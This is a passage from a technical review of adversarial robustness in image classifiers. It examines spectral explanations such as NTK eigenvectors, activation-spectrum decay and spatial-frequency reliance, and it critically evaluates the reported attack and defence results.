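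The 2018 experiments gave no guarantee against stronger attacks. In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020), Awasthi, Jain and colleagues obtained one by combining projections with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If one answer is common enough, a theorem guarantees that, with high probability, no ℓ₂ perturbation below a certain radius can change it. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. If images lie close to a subspace of r dimensions out of n, noise confined to that subspace can be about √(n/r) times stronger before it hides the image. Awasthi and colleagues kept 200 of the 1,024 dimensions in each colour channel, which gives a factor of about 2.3.

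Dividing the certified ℓ₂ radius by κ gives a certified ℓ∞ radius. Without a projection, κ for CIFAR-10 images is √3072, or about 55.42. Awasthi and colleagues found a projection with κ of at most 30.22, so the same ℓ₂ guarantee covers ℓ∞ perturbations about 1.8 times as large. These perturbations are to the image's cosine coefficients rather than its pixels, so the figures are not directly comparable with the usual pixel limit of 8/255.

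Among networks with a certified accuracy of at least 35% for ℓ₂ perturbations of size 1 to the pixels, standard accuracy was about 65% with the projection and about 50% with the earlier smoothing method. The earlier method did better at very small radii because the projection discards some detail that helps classify unperturbed images.

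## Robust features as leading eigenvectors of a network's kernel and activations

Two inputs can predict a label equally well and still differ greatly in how much an attacker gains by changing them. Let the label y be 1 or −1 with equal probability. Let x₁ have variance 4 and x₂ variance 0.01, with no correlation between them, and let each have a correlation of 0.5 with the label. In linear regression, the weight of each input is then its correlation with the label divided by its standard deviation, so the prediction is

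0.25x₁ + 5x₂

Each input accounts for a quarter of the label's variance, so optimizing only for accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. But shifting x₁ by 0.1 changes the prediction by 0.025, while shifting x₂ by the same amount changes it by 0.5, twenty times as much.

The directions of x₁ and x₂ are the eigenvectors of the inputs' covariance matrix, with eigenvalues 4 and 0.01. Among equally predictive eigenvectors, sensitivity is inversely proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue, so the leading eigenvectors are a natural place to look for robust features. In the neighbourhood graph of Garg and colleagues, the smoothest eigenvectors had the smallest eigenvalues instead, because the Laplacian measures differences between points rather than similarity. Neural networks compute nonlinear functions of their inputs, so researchers have applied the idea to two other matrices. One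 measures how similarly the network treats two images during training, and the other is the covariance of a layer's outputs.

### The neural tangent kernel

When gradient descent corrects a network's output for one image, it also changes the output for others. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures this side effect. For a network f with weights θ, it is

K(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x) · ∇_θ f(x′)

Each gradient lists how fast the output for one image changes as each weight changes. If the product is large and positive, a training step that raises the output for x′ also raises it for x.

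The kernel normally changes during training, because the gradients depend on the weights. Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Kernels, Data & Physics*, explain why very wide networks are simpler. If each hidden layer has m units, and the weights start at suitable random values, the limits on how far the weights travel and how much the kernel changes both shrink in proportion to 1/√m. A network of infinite width therefore keeps the same kernel throughout. If its output starts at zero and it trains on squared error until it fits n training images X with labels Y, its output for any image x is

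f(x) = K(x, X)ᵀ K(X, X)⁻¹ Y

Here K(X, X) is the n by n matrix of similarities between training images, and K(x, X) lists the similarities between x and each of them.

The network first learns the components of the labels along the eigenvectors of K(X, X) with the largest eigenvalues. After training for a time t at learning rate η, gradient descent has fitted a share 1 − exp(−ηλᵢt) of the component along vᵢ, the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ. For a linear model the kernel is x · x′, and in the regression example the first eigenvalue is 400 times the second. When gradient descent has fitted 98% of the component for x₁, it has fitted only 1% of the one for x₂, and the weights are about 0.245 and 0.05. Stopping there would lose nearly all the accuracy x₂ could add, but a shift of 0.1 in x₂ would move the prediction by only 0.005.

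### Features from the kernel's eigenvectors

The trained network's output is a sum with one term for each eigenvector. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, took these terms as the network's features:

f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = λᵢ⁻¹ K(x, X)ᵀ vᵢ vᵢᵀ Y

The factor vᵢᵀY measures how well the eigenvector matches the training labels, and K(x, X)ᵀvᵢ measures how strongly x resembles the training images in the pattern that vᵢ describes. In the regression example, the two features are 0.25x₁ and 5x₂. On the training images, the eigenvalue cancels out and f⁽ⁱ⁾ takes the values vᵢ(vᵢᵀY). A feature with a small eigenvalue therefore reaches a normal size only because dividing by λᵢ magnifies faint similarities, and this division can also magnify an attacker's changes.

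Tsilivis and Kempe measured a feature's usefulness by its accuracy, whereas Ilyas and colleagues used its correlation with the label. Usefulness is the share of held-out images that the feature classifies correctly on its own, and robustness is the share it still classifies correctly when an FGSM attack targets that feature. They call a useful feature non-robust only if the attack brings its accuracy to about zero. This standard is lenient and FGSM is a weak attack, so they may have counted some fragile features as robust.

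They computed the features for several fully connected and convolutional architectures, on MNIST and on the car and aeroplane images from CIFAR-10. Among the first 100 features, those with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust on both datasets. Many of the others classified images well but failed under attack. The leading features were similar across architectures, and some were easy to interpret. For a picture of a car, the fourth seemed to represent the dominant colour and the fifth horizontal edges, while the useful but non-robust features looked random.

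These are explicit examples of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues had inferred from retraining experiments. The order of learning may also explain why ordinary training loses robustness as it gains accuracy. The network fits robust features first, then gains accuracy from features that an attacker can reverse.

Tsilivis and Kempe also checked that the kernel describes the vulnerability of real networks, at least wide ones trained slowly. They trained two-layer networks with 1,000 and 10,000 hidden units, and computed attacks from the kernel without using the networks' weights. These attacks lowered accuracy about as much as attacks computed on the networks themselves, and both eventually drove it to 0%. Networks that started from different random weights had gradients close to the kernel's, and therefore close to one another's. This would help explain why attacks transfer between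 networks of the same architecture.

If the trailing features caused all the fragility, deleting them should leave a robust classifier. Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the features by measured robustness and rebuilt the classifier from the most robust ones. This gave some robustness on cars and aeroplanes, and worked best with an intermediate number of features. On the ten classes of MNIST, however, they could not get reasonable accuracy without losing robustness, possibly because they had attacked each feature separately, while small shifts in many features can add up. Ilyas and colleagues obtained some robustness by filtering features, but their filter was an adversarially trained network, which may have had better features to begin with.

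### How adversarial training changes the kernel

In networks of ordinary width trained at ordinary learning rates, the kernel changes during training, so the formula for f⁽ⁱ⁾ no longer describes them exactly. One can still compute the kernel at any point in training from the current gradients. Tsilivis and Kempe did this for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, once with ordinary training and once with adversarial training against 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. They measured how far the kernel rotated between two points in training by taking one minus the cosine similarity of its matrices, which ignores changes in overall size.

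Both kernels rotated quickly at first. The adversarially trained network's kernel moved farther, but it stopped rotating and growing after a few epochs (passes through the training data). The other kernel kept growing, and its norm became orders of magnitude larger. The squares of the 20 largest eigenvalues also made up a greater share of the sum of all squared eigenvalues in the adversarially trained network's kernel, and this difference persisted through training.

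Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that adversarial training both changes the robust features and makes the network depend on them more. The second claim assumes that the leading features of the changed kernel are robust, which they had observed only for fixed kernels and unperturbed training data. One further result supports a link between leading features and robustness. When they used FGSM instead of PGD for adversarial training on MNIST, the share of the leading eigenvalues fell below its level in ordinary training. They think this is probably connected to FGSM training's known tendency to fail.

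Freezing the kernel partway through adversarial training did not make training collapse, but progress seemed to stall, and the gap between standard and robust accuracy was larger the earlier the kernel was frozen. The early period in which the kernel changes fastest therefore seems to matter for robustness, and a theory that assumes a fixed kernel does not describe this period.

### Projecting the last layer onto selected eigenvectors

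Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, turned from the kernel to the network's activations, and used their eigenvectors to defend networks that someone has already trained. The network's score for class c is β_cᵀφ(x), where φ(x) lists the outputs of the last hidden layer and β_c the weights for that class. For a feature f that is a linear transformation of φ, they define the robustness for class c as

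s_c(f) = E[ min y_c β_cᵀ f(x̃) ], with the minimum over all x̃ within an ℓ₂ distance Δ of x

where y_c is the target output for the class. This adapts the robust usefulness of Ilyas and colleagues to the last hidden layer.

Let Σ be the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ, which is the covariance matrix if the outputs have mean zero, with eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors uᵢ. Singh and colleagues derive a lower bound on s_c(f) and look for the projection that makes it as large as possible. Among projections onto K eigenvectors of Σ, the best one keeps those with the highest values of

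λᵢ (β_cᵀuᵢ)²

The defence computes these values from the training images, selects the top K eigenvectors for each class, and projects the final layer's weights onto all the selected eigenvectors together. Only those weights change, so the network runs as fast as before.

Despite its name, the score measures how much a direction contributes to the prediction, not how far an attacker can move the prediction along it. In the regression example, with the two inputs as φ, the score is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 for x₁ and 0.01 × 5² = 0.25 for x₂. But for perturbations of size 0.1, the definition gives a robustness of 0.25 − 0.025 = 0.225 for x₁ and 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 for x₂. The score does not reflect this difference because the lower bound subtracts the same penalty from every projection, based on the sensitivity of the whole layer. Singh and colleagues prove that the score equals the information a direction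 carries about the class, and present this as an advantage because the projection then loses little accuracy. But it also means that their theorem gives little reason to expect the discarded directions to be the fragile ones.

They also offer a proof that leading NTK features are more robust. Under a smoothness assumption, a bounded perturbation can change f⁽ⁱ⁾ by at most a constant times 1/λᵢ. This limit is lower for leading features, but that does not prove they change less. For example, if a trailing feature's eigenvector is orthogonal to the labels (vᵢᵀY = 0), no perturbation can change that feature. In the regression example, the limits differ by a factor of 400 and the actual sensitivities by a factor of 20. Singh and colleagues checked the result on a one-layer linear network with random 100-dimensional data, which is too simple a setting to reveal much about image classifiers. The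 robustness of leading NTK features is therefore still mainly an empirical finding.

In their analysis of gradient descent, the network learns the directions with large eigenvalues first, but these directions are robust only if they align with the signal that predicts the label. The NTK result does not include this condition. As with the graph features of Garg and colleagues, a feature can vary widely without being relevant to the label.

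The table gives the projection's results under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, with K equal to the number of classes. The wide networks came from earlier work on adversarial training.

| Network | Dataset | Attack | Standard accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | PGD | 95.28%, 88.53% | 1.02%, 4.35% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | PGD | 83.53%, 83.22% | 42.20%, 43.29% |
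| ResNet-18, TRADES | CIFAR-10 | PGD | 81.22%, 80.68% | 51.93%, 53.50% |
| Wide network, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 89.69%, 89.60% | 59.53%, 60.72% |
| Wide network, adversarial training | CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | 63.66%, 63.01% | 31.08%, 31.29% |

### Whether the gains survive informed attacks

Singh and colleagues computed the attacks in the table on the projected network, with full knowledge of the defence. The projection only replaces one set of weights with another, so the network remains differentiable. However, their own results suggest that PGD missed many adversarial examples.

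In one test, Singh and colleagues attacked the projected networks and applied the resulting images to the original networks. This lowered the accuracy of the original adversarially trained ResNet-18 to 34.80%, while a direct attack had lowered it only to 42.20%. For a network trained against a different attack loss, the figures were 3.92% and about 40%. They took this as evidence that attacking the projected network produces stronger adversarial examples. The result also resembles one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed, since an attack without access to a network's gradients should not beat one that has it. The direct attack overestimated the robustness of the original networks, and it may also have overestimated that of the projected ones.

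The results with temperature scaling give another reason for doubt. This method divides all of a network's class scores by one positive number to make its confidence more realistic. It doesn't change which score is highest, so it cannot change true robust accuracy. Yet with temperature scaling, the projected ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD was 50.08% instead of 43.29%, and the apparent benefit of the projection rose from about one percentage point to seven. Standard accuracies in the two experiments differ by up to a point, so the networks may not have been identical, but that difference is too small to explain the increase. It is more likely that rescaling the scores weakened the gradients that PGD follows.

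AutoAttack gives better evidence, because one of its loss functions is unaffected by the scale of the scores and one of its attacks uses no gradients. Under AutoAttack, the projection raised accuracy by 1.19 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.21 on CIFAR-100. Even the CIFAR-10 figure is doubtful, because the projected network was 60.72% accurate under AutoAttack but 60.21% accurate under FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks. If both tests used the same settings, the true gain was at most 0.68 points. The projection may help a little, but it is not a substantial defence.

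On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained ResNet-18s did best with K = 10, the number of classes, and their eigenvalues drop sharply after the tenth. Late in training, a network's last hidden layer tends to give all images of a class nearly the same outputs. The directions with the most variance then separate the ten classes, so variance in this layer largely reflects the labels. Variance in earlier layers need not do so. When Singh and colleagues applied the projection one layer earlier, accuracy under PGD fell from 42.20% to 36.06%.

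### How fast the activation spectrum decays

Some researchers have studied all of a layer's eigenvalues instead of selecting a few leading directions. The idea comes from neuroscience, as Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) describe in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*. In 2019, Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice viewing thousands of images. For natural images, the variance along the n-th eigenvector of the neurons' activity fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, starting from about the tenth.

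A 1/n spectrum lies between one concentrated in a few directions and one spread evenly over all of them. With 2,000 directions and an exact 1/n law, the first 880 or so hold 90% of the variance. Reaching 90% would take 1,800 directions if all had equal variance, and two under a 1/n³ law.

Stringer and colleagues explained the law by smoothness. Suppose an animal sees a line at an angle a, and its neural code consists of waves cos(ka) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where the k-th has variance λₖ. A wave with k cycles has a slope proportional to k√λₖ, so the average squared slope of the whole code is proportional to the sum of k²λₖ. This sum is finite only if λₖ falls faster than 1/k³. For images that vary in d independent ways, the number of waves with up to k cycles grows as kᵈ. The n-th wave then has about n^(1/d) cycles, and the eigenvalues must fall faster than

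n^−(1 + 2/d)

The exponent is 3 for d = 1, 1.2 for d = 10 and 1.02 for d = 100. Natural images vary in many ways, so a smooth code for them needs a decay only slightly faster than 1/n. With a slower decay, the finest components would have so much variance that a tiny change in the image could change the code abruptly. Stringer and colleagues conjectured that the mouse cortex represents as much detail as it can while keeping its code smooth.

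Their theorem concerns infinitely many neurons and shows that a smooth code must have a fast-decaying spectrum, but the converse is false. For example, a layer in which a single unit jumps from 0 to 1 at some brightness has only one nonzero eigenvalue, the fastest decay possible, yet an attacker can flip its output for any image near the jump. The argument also concerns the average slope over all images, while an attacker looks for the worst direction at each image.

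### Imposing the law on artificial networks

Nassar and colleagues tested whether a 1/n spectrum makes artificial networks more robust. They added a penalty to the training loss that compares each eigenvalue λₙ, from the tenth on, with a target γₙ proportional to 1/n and equal to λₙ at n = 10. If the tenth eigenvalue is 2, for example, the target for the twentieth is 1 and for the hundredth 0.2. With rₙ = λₙ/γₙ, each eigenvalue adds an amount proportional to

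(rₙ − 1)² + max(0, rₙ − 1)

An eigenvalue 50% above its target adds 0.75 to the penalty, and one 50% below adds 0.25. The penalty is therefore larger for spectra that decay too slowly, as it should be under the smoothness argument.

Their first network had one hidden layer of 2,000 units and was trained to classify MNIST digits without any attacked images. With the penalty, its spectrum followed the 1/n law closely, and it was significantly more accurate under both FGSM and 40-step PGD than the same network without the penalty. The penalised network was still far less robust than the best defences. Both attacks rely on gradients, and the hidden units were sigmoids, which have almost no slope when their input is large. An attack without gradients would have helped check whether the penalty had simply pushed the units into that flat range.

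The result also fits the theory less well than it first appears. The ordinary network needed far fewer directions than the penalised one to account for 90% of its variance. If a spectrum that decays too slowly were the main cause of fragility, the ordinary network should not have been the more fragile one. Stringer and colleagues' conjecture allows for a spectrum that decays too fast, but they expected that to cause a loss of detail. Nassar and colleagues suggest that the penalised network learned more relevant features, based on maps of which pixels affect its eigenvalues. That may well be right, but it is a different explanation from smoothness.

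In a second experiment, Nassar and colleagues took networks with three hidden layers and whitened the outputs of the second, rescaling them so that every direction had variance 1. The smoothness argument concerns only the code in the last hidden layer, so imposing the 1/n law there should be enough to restore robustness. Whitening made fully connected networks much less robust, and imposing the law on the last hidden layer did not reverse this. In convolutional networks, imposing the law did improve robustness.

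Whitening is the closest these studies come to manipulating the spectrum directly, and the regression example suggests how it harms robustness. Whitening halves the component along a direction with variance 4 and multiplies the component along one with variance 0.01 by ten, so a perturbation along the second grows twentyfold relative to one along the first. But the same experiment could be evidence about amplification rather than the shape of the spectrum, since any step that enlarged the low-variance directions would help the attacker.

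In the first MNIST experiment, the more robust network had its variance spread over more directions, but a later comparison points the other way. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) compares ordinary end-to-end training with a local learning method called GAL. In both cases the spectrum follows two successive power laws with different exponents. The second part decays more slowly in the end-to-end networks, and the paper attributes their weaker robustness to this. Both findings could be correct if robustness is greatest at some intermediate rate of decay. However, the two training methods may also produce different features, and the spectrum may be a by-product of that difference. The paper also notes that recent recordings from mouse visual cortex show a similar break between two power laws, so a single 1/n law may be too simple even for the brain, which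 inspired it.

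## Robust features and spatial frequency in images

Raw images also have a covariance matrix, whose eigenvectors are approximately waves of brightness. The waves with the fewest cycles have the most variance. If high-variance features tend to be robust, a robust network should rely on coarse patterns and a fragile one on fine detail. This prediction is easier to test than those of the other spectral accounts, because researchers can remove the fine detail from an image and see how a network responds.

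### Why natural images vary most at low frequencies

The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each a pattern of evenly spaced light and dark stripes. A wave's spatial frequency k is the number of cycles that fit across the image, its amplitude is the contrast of the stripes, and its phase determines where they lie. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the finest vertical stripes alternate from one pixel to the next, so k is 16. A row of four pixels shows how the sum works:

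(8, 4, 2, 2) = 4·(1, 1, 1, 1) + 3·(1, 0, −1, 0) + 1·(0, 1, 0, −1) + 1·(1, −1, 1, −1)

The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) represents the average brightness. The patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) complete one cycle across the row, and (1, −1, 1, −1) completes two.

Suppose that the statistics of images do not depend on position, so that the covariance of two pixels depends only on how far apart they are. Treat the row as a ring, and let each pixel have variance 1, a covariance of 0.7 with each neighbour and a covariance of 0.5 with the pixel opposite. The covariance matrix is

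M = [ 1  0.7  0.5  0.7 ; 0.7  1  0.7  0.5 ; 0.5  0.7  1  0.7 ; 0.7  0.5  0.7  1 ]

Multiplying by M scales (1, 1, 1, 1) by 2.9, both one-cycle patterns by 0.5, and (1, −1, 1, −1) by 0.1. These patterns are therefore eigenvectors of M, and the variance along them falls as their frequency rises.

The same holds for images of any size. Let c(r) be the covariance of two pixels separated by r, and write a wave in complex form as exp(iωq), where q is the position. Applying the covariance matrix to the wave gives, at position p,

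Σ_q c(p − q) exp(iωq) = exp(iωp) · Σ_r c(r) exp(−iωr)

The right-hand side is the same wave multiplied by a number that does not depend on p. This number, the eigenvalue, is the average power of images at that frequency. The claim that low-frequency features are robust is then a case of the claim that high-variance features are robust. Photographs meet the condition only roughly, since the sky is usually at the top and the subject near the middle, and a real image does not wrap around at its edges.

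Neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface and so have similar brightness, which means fine stripes carry little of an image's power. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, averaged the Fourier amplitudes of the CIFAR-10 validation images and found them concentrated at low frequencies. In photographs generally, the typical amplitude at spatial frequency k is roughly proportional to 1/k. If it is 1 at k = 1, it is 0.25 at k = 4 and about 0.06 at k = 16. A perturbation of amplitude 0.05 is 5% of the typical amplitude at k = 1 but 80% at k = 16. If both waves predict the label equally well, a linear classifier is 16 times as sensitive to the finer one.

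Under the same law, waves with up to 8 cycles make up about a quarter of all waves with up to 16 cycles but account for about three quarters of the variance. Photographs therefore hardly vary along most of the directions open to an attacker.

### The frequency hypothesis

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* is a recent defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) describes earlier work as generally finding low-frequency features more robust than high-frequency ones. The usual explanation combines three claims:

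- Photographs contain weak high-frequency patterns that predict the label.
- Ordinary training makes networks depend on these patterns, and this is why small perturbations fool them.
- Adversarial training makes networks robust by shifting their dependence to low frequencies.

If all three are right, the useful but non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe are mainly fine detail. The variance argument can't establish this because it applies only to linear features that predict the label equally well. In a deep network, a small change in a coarse pattern can sharply change the output, however much that pattern varies across photographs.

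Experiments provide good evidence that fine detail predicts labels. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs after removing either the high or the low frequencies. Networks classified more than 50% of the high-frequency pictures correctly, even though these were nearly invisible to people. Accuracy was above 30% on pictures with only the lowest frequencies, which looked like blobs of colour. The two claims about what makes a network fragile or robust are harder to test.

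### The Fourier heat map and the spectrum of attacks

To measure a network's sensitivity to each frequency, Yin and colleagues added single waves to test images. Let Uᵢⱼ be a wave with horizontal frequency i and vertical frequency j, scaled to an ℓ₂ norm of 1. The altered image is

X′ = X + r · v · Uᵢⱼ

where v sets the size of the wave and r is 1 or −1 at random. They did this separately in each colour channel and recorded the error rate for every pair of frequencies. Plotting the error rates on a grid, with the lowest frequencies in the centre, gives the Fourier heat map.

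On CIFAR-10, with v = 4 and 1,000 test images, an ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained network made far fewer errors at high frequencies and slightly more at the very lowest. Training on images with random Gaussian noise had much the same effect. In another test, with random noise only at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

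The heat map shows average sensitivity to fixed waves that are at least eight times as large as the usual ℓ₂ limit of 0.5. Yin and colleagues therefore also ran PGD attacks and averaged the Fourier amplitudes of the successful perturbations. Perturbations that fooled the ordinary network were spread about evenly over all frequencies, so fine detail made up a far larger share of them than it does of photographs. Those that fooled the adversarially trained network were concentrated in low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images.

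A similar difference appears when images are damaged by accident. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of three networks, one with a filter in front that removes high frequencies. Noise and blur mainly change the high frequencies of an image, and fog mainly changes the low ones.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Network behind a low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
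| Unaltered | 96.26% | 87.25% | 92.35% |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 82.75% | 74.47% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.73% | 82.13% | 89.29% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 72.63% | 81.91% |

Adversarial training and the filter both improve accuracy on images with noise or blur and reduce it on images with fog. If adversarial training only biased networks toward low frequencies, the filter should also protect against attacks.

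### Why removing fine detail does not stop an attacker

Yin and colleagues argued that low-pass filtering should not make a network robust to worst-case perturbations. The ordinary network makes errors at nearly every frequency, and a low-pass filter leaves low-frequency perturbations unchanged, so an attacker restricted to those frequencies should still find many errors to exploit. For the same reason, they did not expect robustness from JPEG compression, which discards fine detail and which several groups had proposed as a defence. Their argument is an inference from the heat map, which measures average errors in a network without a filter, and not a measurement of the robust accuracy of filtered networks.

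Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, tested a weaker attacker who does not know about the filter. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 and then applied low-pass filters with different cutoffs. With a very low cutoff, convolutional networks did equally badly on attacked and natural images, because too little of the image was left. As the filter let through more detail, accuracy on the attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero.

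Chen and colleagues go well beyond their experiment when they conclude that simply filtering out the middle and high frequencies can effectively reduce the vulnerability of convolutional networks. Even against an attacker unaware of the defence, the best cutoff left about 60% of the images misclassified, and an attacker who knew the cutoff could put the whole perturbation below it.

### Attacks at chosen frequencies

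Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, built such an attacker. They used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that JPEG also uses, with 64 frequencies in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. At each step, their version of PGD transforms the gradient into frequencies, sets those outside a chosen band to zero, and transforms the result back before taking the sign:

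step = α · sign( D⁻¹( M ⊙ D(∇ₓL) ) )

Here D is the transform, and M is a mask with ones inside the band and zeros outside. Taking the sign lets some of the perturbation leak into other frequencies, so the ℓ∞ attacks are only approximately confined to the band, while the ℓ₂ attacks are confined to it exactly.

The results matched the hypothesis on CIFAR-10, where high-frequency attacks worked better on an ordinary network and low-frequency attacks worked better on an adversarially trained one. They did not match it on ImageNet or Tiny-ImageNet, where attacks on ordinary networks already concentrated on low and middle frequencies. Adversarial training on those datasets improved robustness at every frequency without changing which ones were most vulnerable. Maiya and colleagues concluded that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset, and that researchers had generalised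 too readily from CIFAR-10.

They also found that the frequencies needed to classify unattacked images differed between datasets. Randomly removing 90% of the components in the lowest quarter of the frequencies during training reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny-ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest quarter had almost no effect except on CIFAR-10.

Image size does not seem to explain this. A given frequency in an 8-by-8 block corresponds to seven times as many cycles across a 224-pixel ImageNet picture as across a CIFAR-10 one, so "low" does not mean the same in both. But the pattern of attacks stayed similar when Maiya and colleagues shrank the larger images and trained new networks on them. It also held for a second architecture and for ℓ₂ attacks. They did not identify which property of the photographs is responsible.

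The frequencies at which attacks do damage also depend on the architecture. In the filtering experiments of Chen and colleagues, convolutional networks were almost as accurate on attacked images as on natural ones at low frequencies. Vision transformers were 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images at those frequencies, and most of the damage came from low and middle frequencies. Adversarial training changed the pattern for convolutional networks. When they swapped frequencies between attacked and natural images, most of the damage came from the attack's middle and high frequencies for an ordinary ResNet-18, but from its low and middle frequencies for an adversarially trained version.

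A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can be attacked through both low and high frequencies. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL-2B on 400 multiple-choice questions, with perturbations limited to 8/255. PGD succeeded on 79.0% of the questions when restricted to low frequencies and on 82.25% when restricted to high ones, a difference of 13 questions. Random noise in either band changed about half of the answers, so the success rates overstate how much the attacks added. The experiment also covers only one small model without adversarial training. It is still a clear counterexample to the idea that an ordinary network's weakness lies in fine detail, because removing all the high frequencies would not stop the low-frequency attack.

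### Training networks to use chosen frequencies

A filter limits what reaches the network but does not change how sensitive the network is to the rest. The hypothesis might survive if the network had to learn to rely on low frequencies. Maiya and colleagues tried something close to this by changing the perturbations used in adversarial training:

perturbation step = λ · (low-frequency step) + (1 − λ) · (high-frequency step)

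On Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, raising λ increased robustness and lowered standard accuracy, although on ImageNet robustness fell steeply once λ reached 0.9. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then collapsed. Adversarial training evidently has to cover the frequencies at which a network is vulnerable, and those differ between datasets. But these networks were still trained on attacked images, so the experiment does not show whether relying on low frequencies is enough to make a network robust without such training.

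Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, addressed that question without adversarial training. They studied networks trained both to classify images and to match human brain activity in their last hidden layer. Such networks are more robust than ordinary ones, and the advantage grows when the activity comes from later stages of the visual system. One proposed reason is that matching brain activity makes a network rely more on low frequencies. Another is that it makes the network rely more on a narrow middle band, from 28 to 56 cycles per image, which people seem to use to recognise objects.

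Shao and colleagues compared seven of these networks and three controls with an ordinary ResNet-18. They used the share of successful PGD perturbations in each band to measure how much a network relied on that band, and correlated changes in this share with gains in robustness.

Next, they trained new networks to rely on a chosen band. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they randomised only the phases outside the band and kept all the amplitudes the same, so only the chosen band still showed recognisable shapes. They trained five networks for each condition on 50 ImageNet classes and attacked them with PGD at perturbation limits from 1/255 to 7/255. The table shows the correlations alongside the training results, with dashes for untested combinations.

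| Band, in cycles per image | Rank correlation between reliance and robustness | Robustness after training toward the band |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 | About the same or slightly higher |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 | – |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 | Lower |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 | – |
| Below 3.5 and 28 to 56 together | – | Lower |

Training networks to rely on the middle band made them more fragile, although the correlations alone would suggest that this band was almost certainly the source of robustness. The training worked as intended, because attacks on these networks shifted toward the chosen band. In networks trained to rely on low frequencies, the shift was much larger than in the brain-matched networks, but the gain in robustness was much smaller. It is unclear whether there was any gain, because the paper's results section reports modest improvements while its methods section describes every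 frequency-trained network as comparable to the ordinary one or worse in robustness.

Low frequencies seem to contribute to robustness. When Shao and colleagues scrambled only the band below 3.5 cycles, robustness fell more than when they scrambled only the middle band.

Altering a share of the training images may also be a poor imitation of the brain, where individual cells respond to different frequencies. Shao and colleagues mention earlier work that gained robustness by placing a fixed blurring layer in front of a network. They note that such a layer also changes the gradients that attacks use, so the gain in robustness may partly reflect weaker attacks.

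Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a diffusion model's internal features and attacked it with PGD. The perturbations had little high-frequency content, much like perturbations that attack an adversarially trained network. The classifier withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but it needed adversarial training to become competitive. A network can therefore have the frequency profile of a robust network but only a little of its robustness.

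### Frequency and position together

The power at each frequency doesn't include phase, which determines where things are in an image. A sharp edge and noise can have the same power at every frequency, but an edge appears only when the phases of many waves line up at one place. The covariance matrix doesn't capture this alignment, so the variance argument applies equally to the edge and the noise.

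Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise whose average strength at each frequency matched that of fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell to 46.26%, compared with 74.29% for an ordinary network. Maiya and colleagues later objected that adversarial training with low-frequency perturbations does protect against low-frequency attacks. Their objection is compatible with the fog result, in which the noise and the fog shared a spectrum but differed in structure.

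Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural Jammers* that non-robust features depend jointly on frequency and position. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 unaltered images of the ImageNet validation set. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 images, and only the robust network was right on another 2,140. They attribute the 2,140 cases to "natural jammers", non-robust patterns that point to the wrong class even in images that have not been attacked.

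With all frequencies above 50 cycles per image removed, the ordinary network correctly classified 31.8% of the 2,140 jammed images. It still correctly classified 85.1% of the images that both networks had got right. A stronger filter, which removed frequencies above 30 cycles per image, reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 23.7% on the 5,002 images that only it had classified correctly. Fine detail therefore led the network to misclassify some images, but the network needed it to classify others correctly.

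Zhang and colleagues then combined the fine detail of jammed images with the coarse structure of images that both networks had classified correctly. Only 0.17% of the combined images received the jammed image's wrong label. Recombining the detail and structure of the same jammed image preserved its wrong label in 99.9% of cases. They infer that the detail misleads a network only when it lines up with the structure of its own image, and call this spectral-spatial locking.

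This interpretation is plausible, but the way Zhang and colleagues selected the images could produce much of the result. By definition, the ordinary network was wrong on every jammed image, so any alteration that changes some of its predictions can only raise its accuracy on them. They also trimmed 2% from the edges of the images and resized them, which removes little fine detail. This took 738 of the 2,140 images out of the jammed set and brought in 873 new ones. The share that left was about as large as the share the filter corrected, although some left because the robust network now failed on them. Many jammed images may lie close to a decision boundary, where almost any change can correct them. The transplanted detail went into images that both networks had classified correctly, and these would be harder to push into another class whether or not position mattered.

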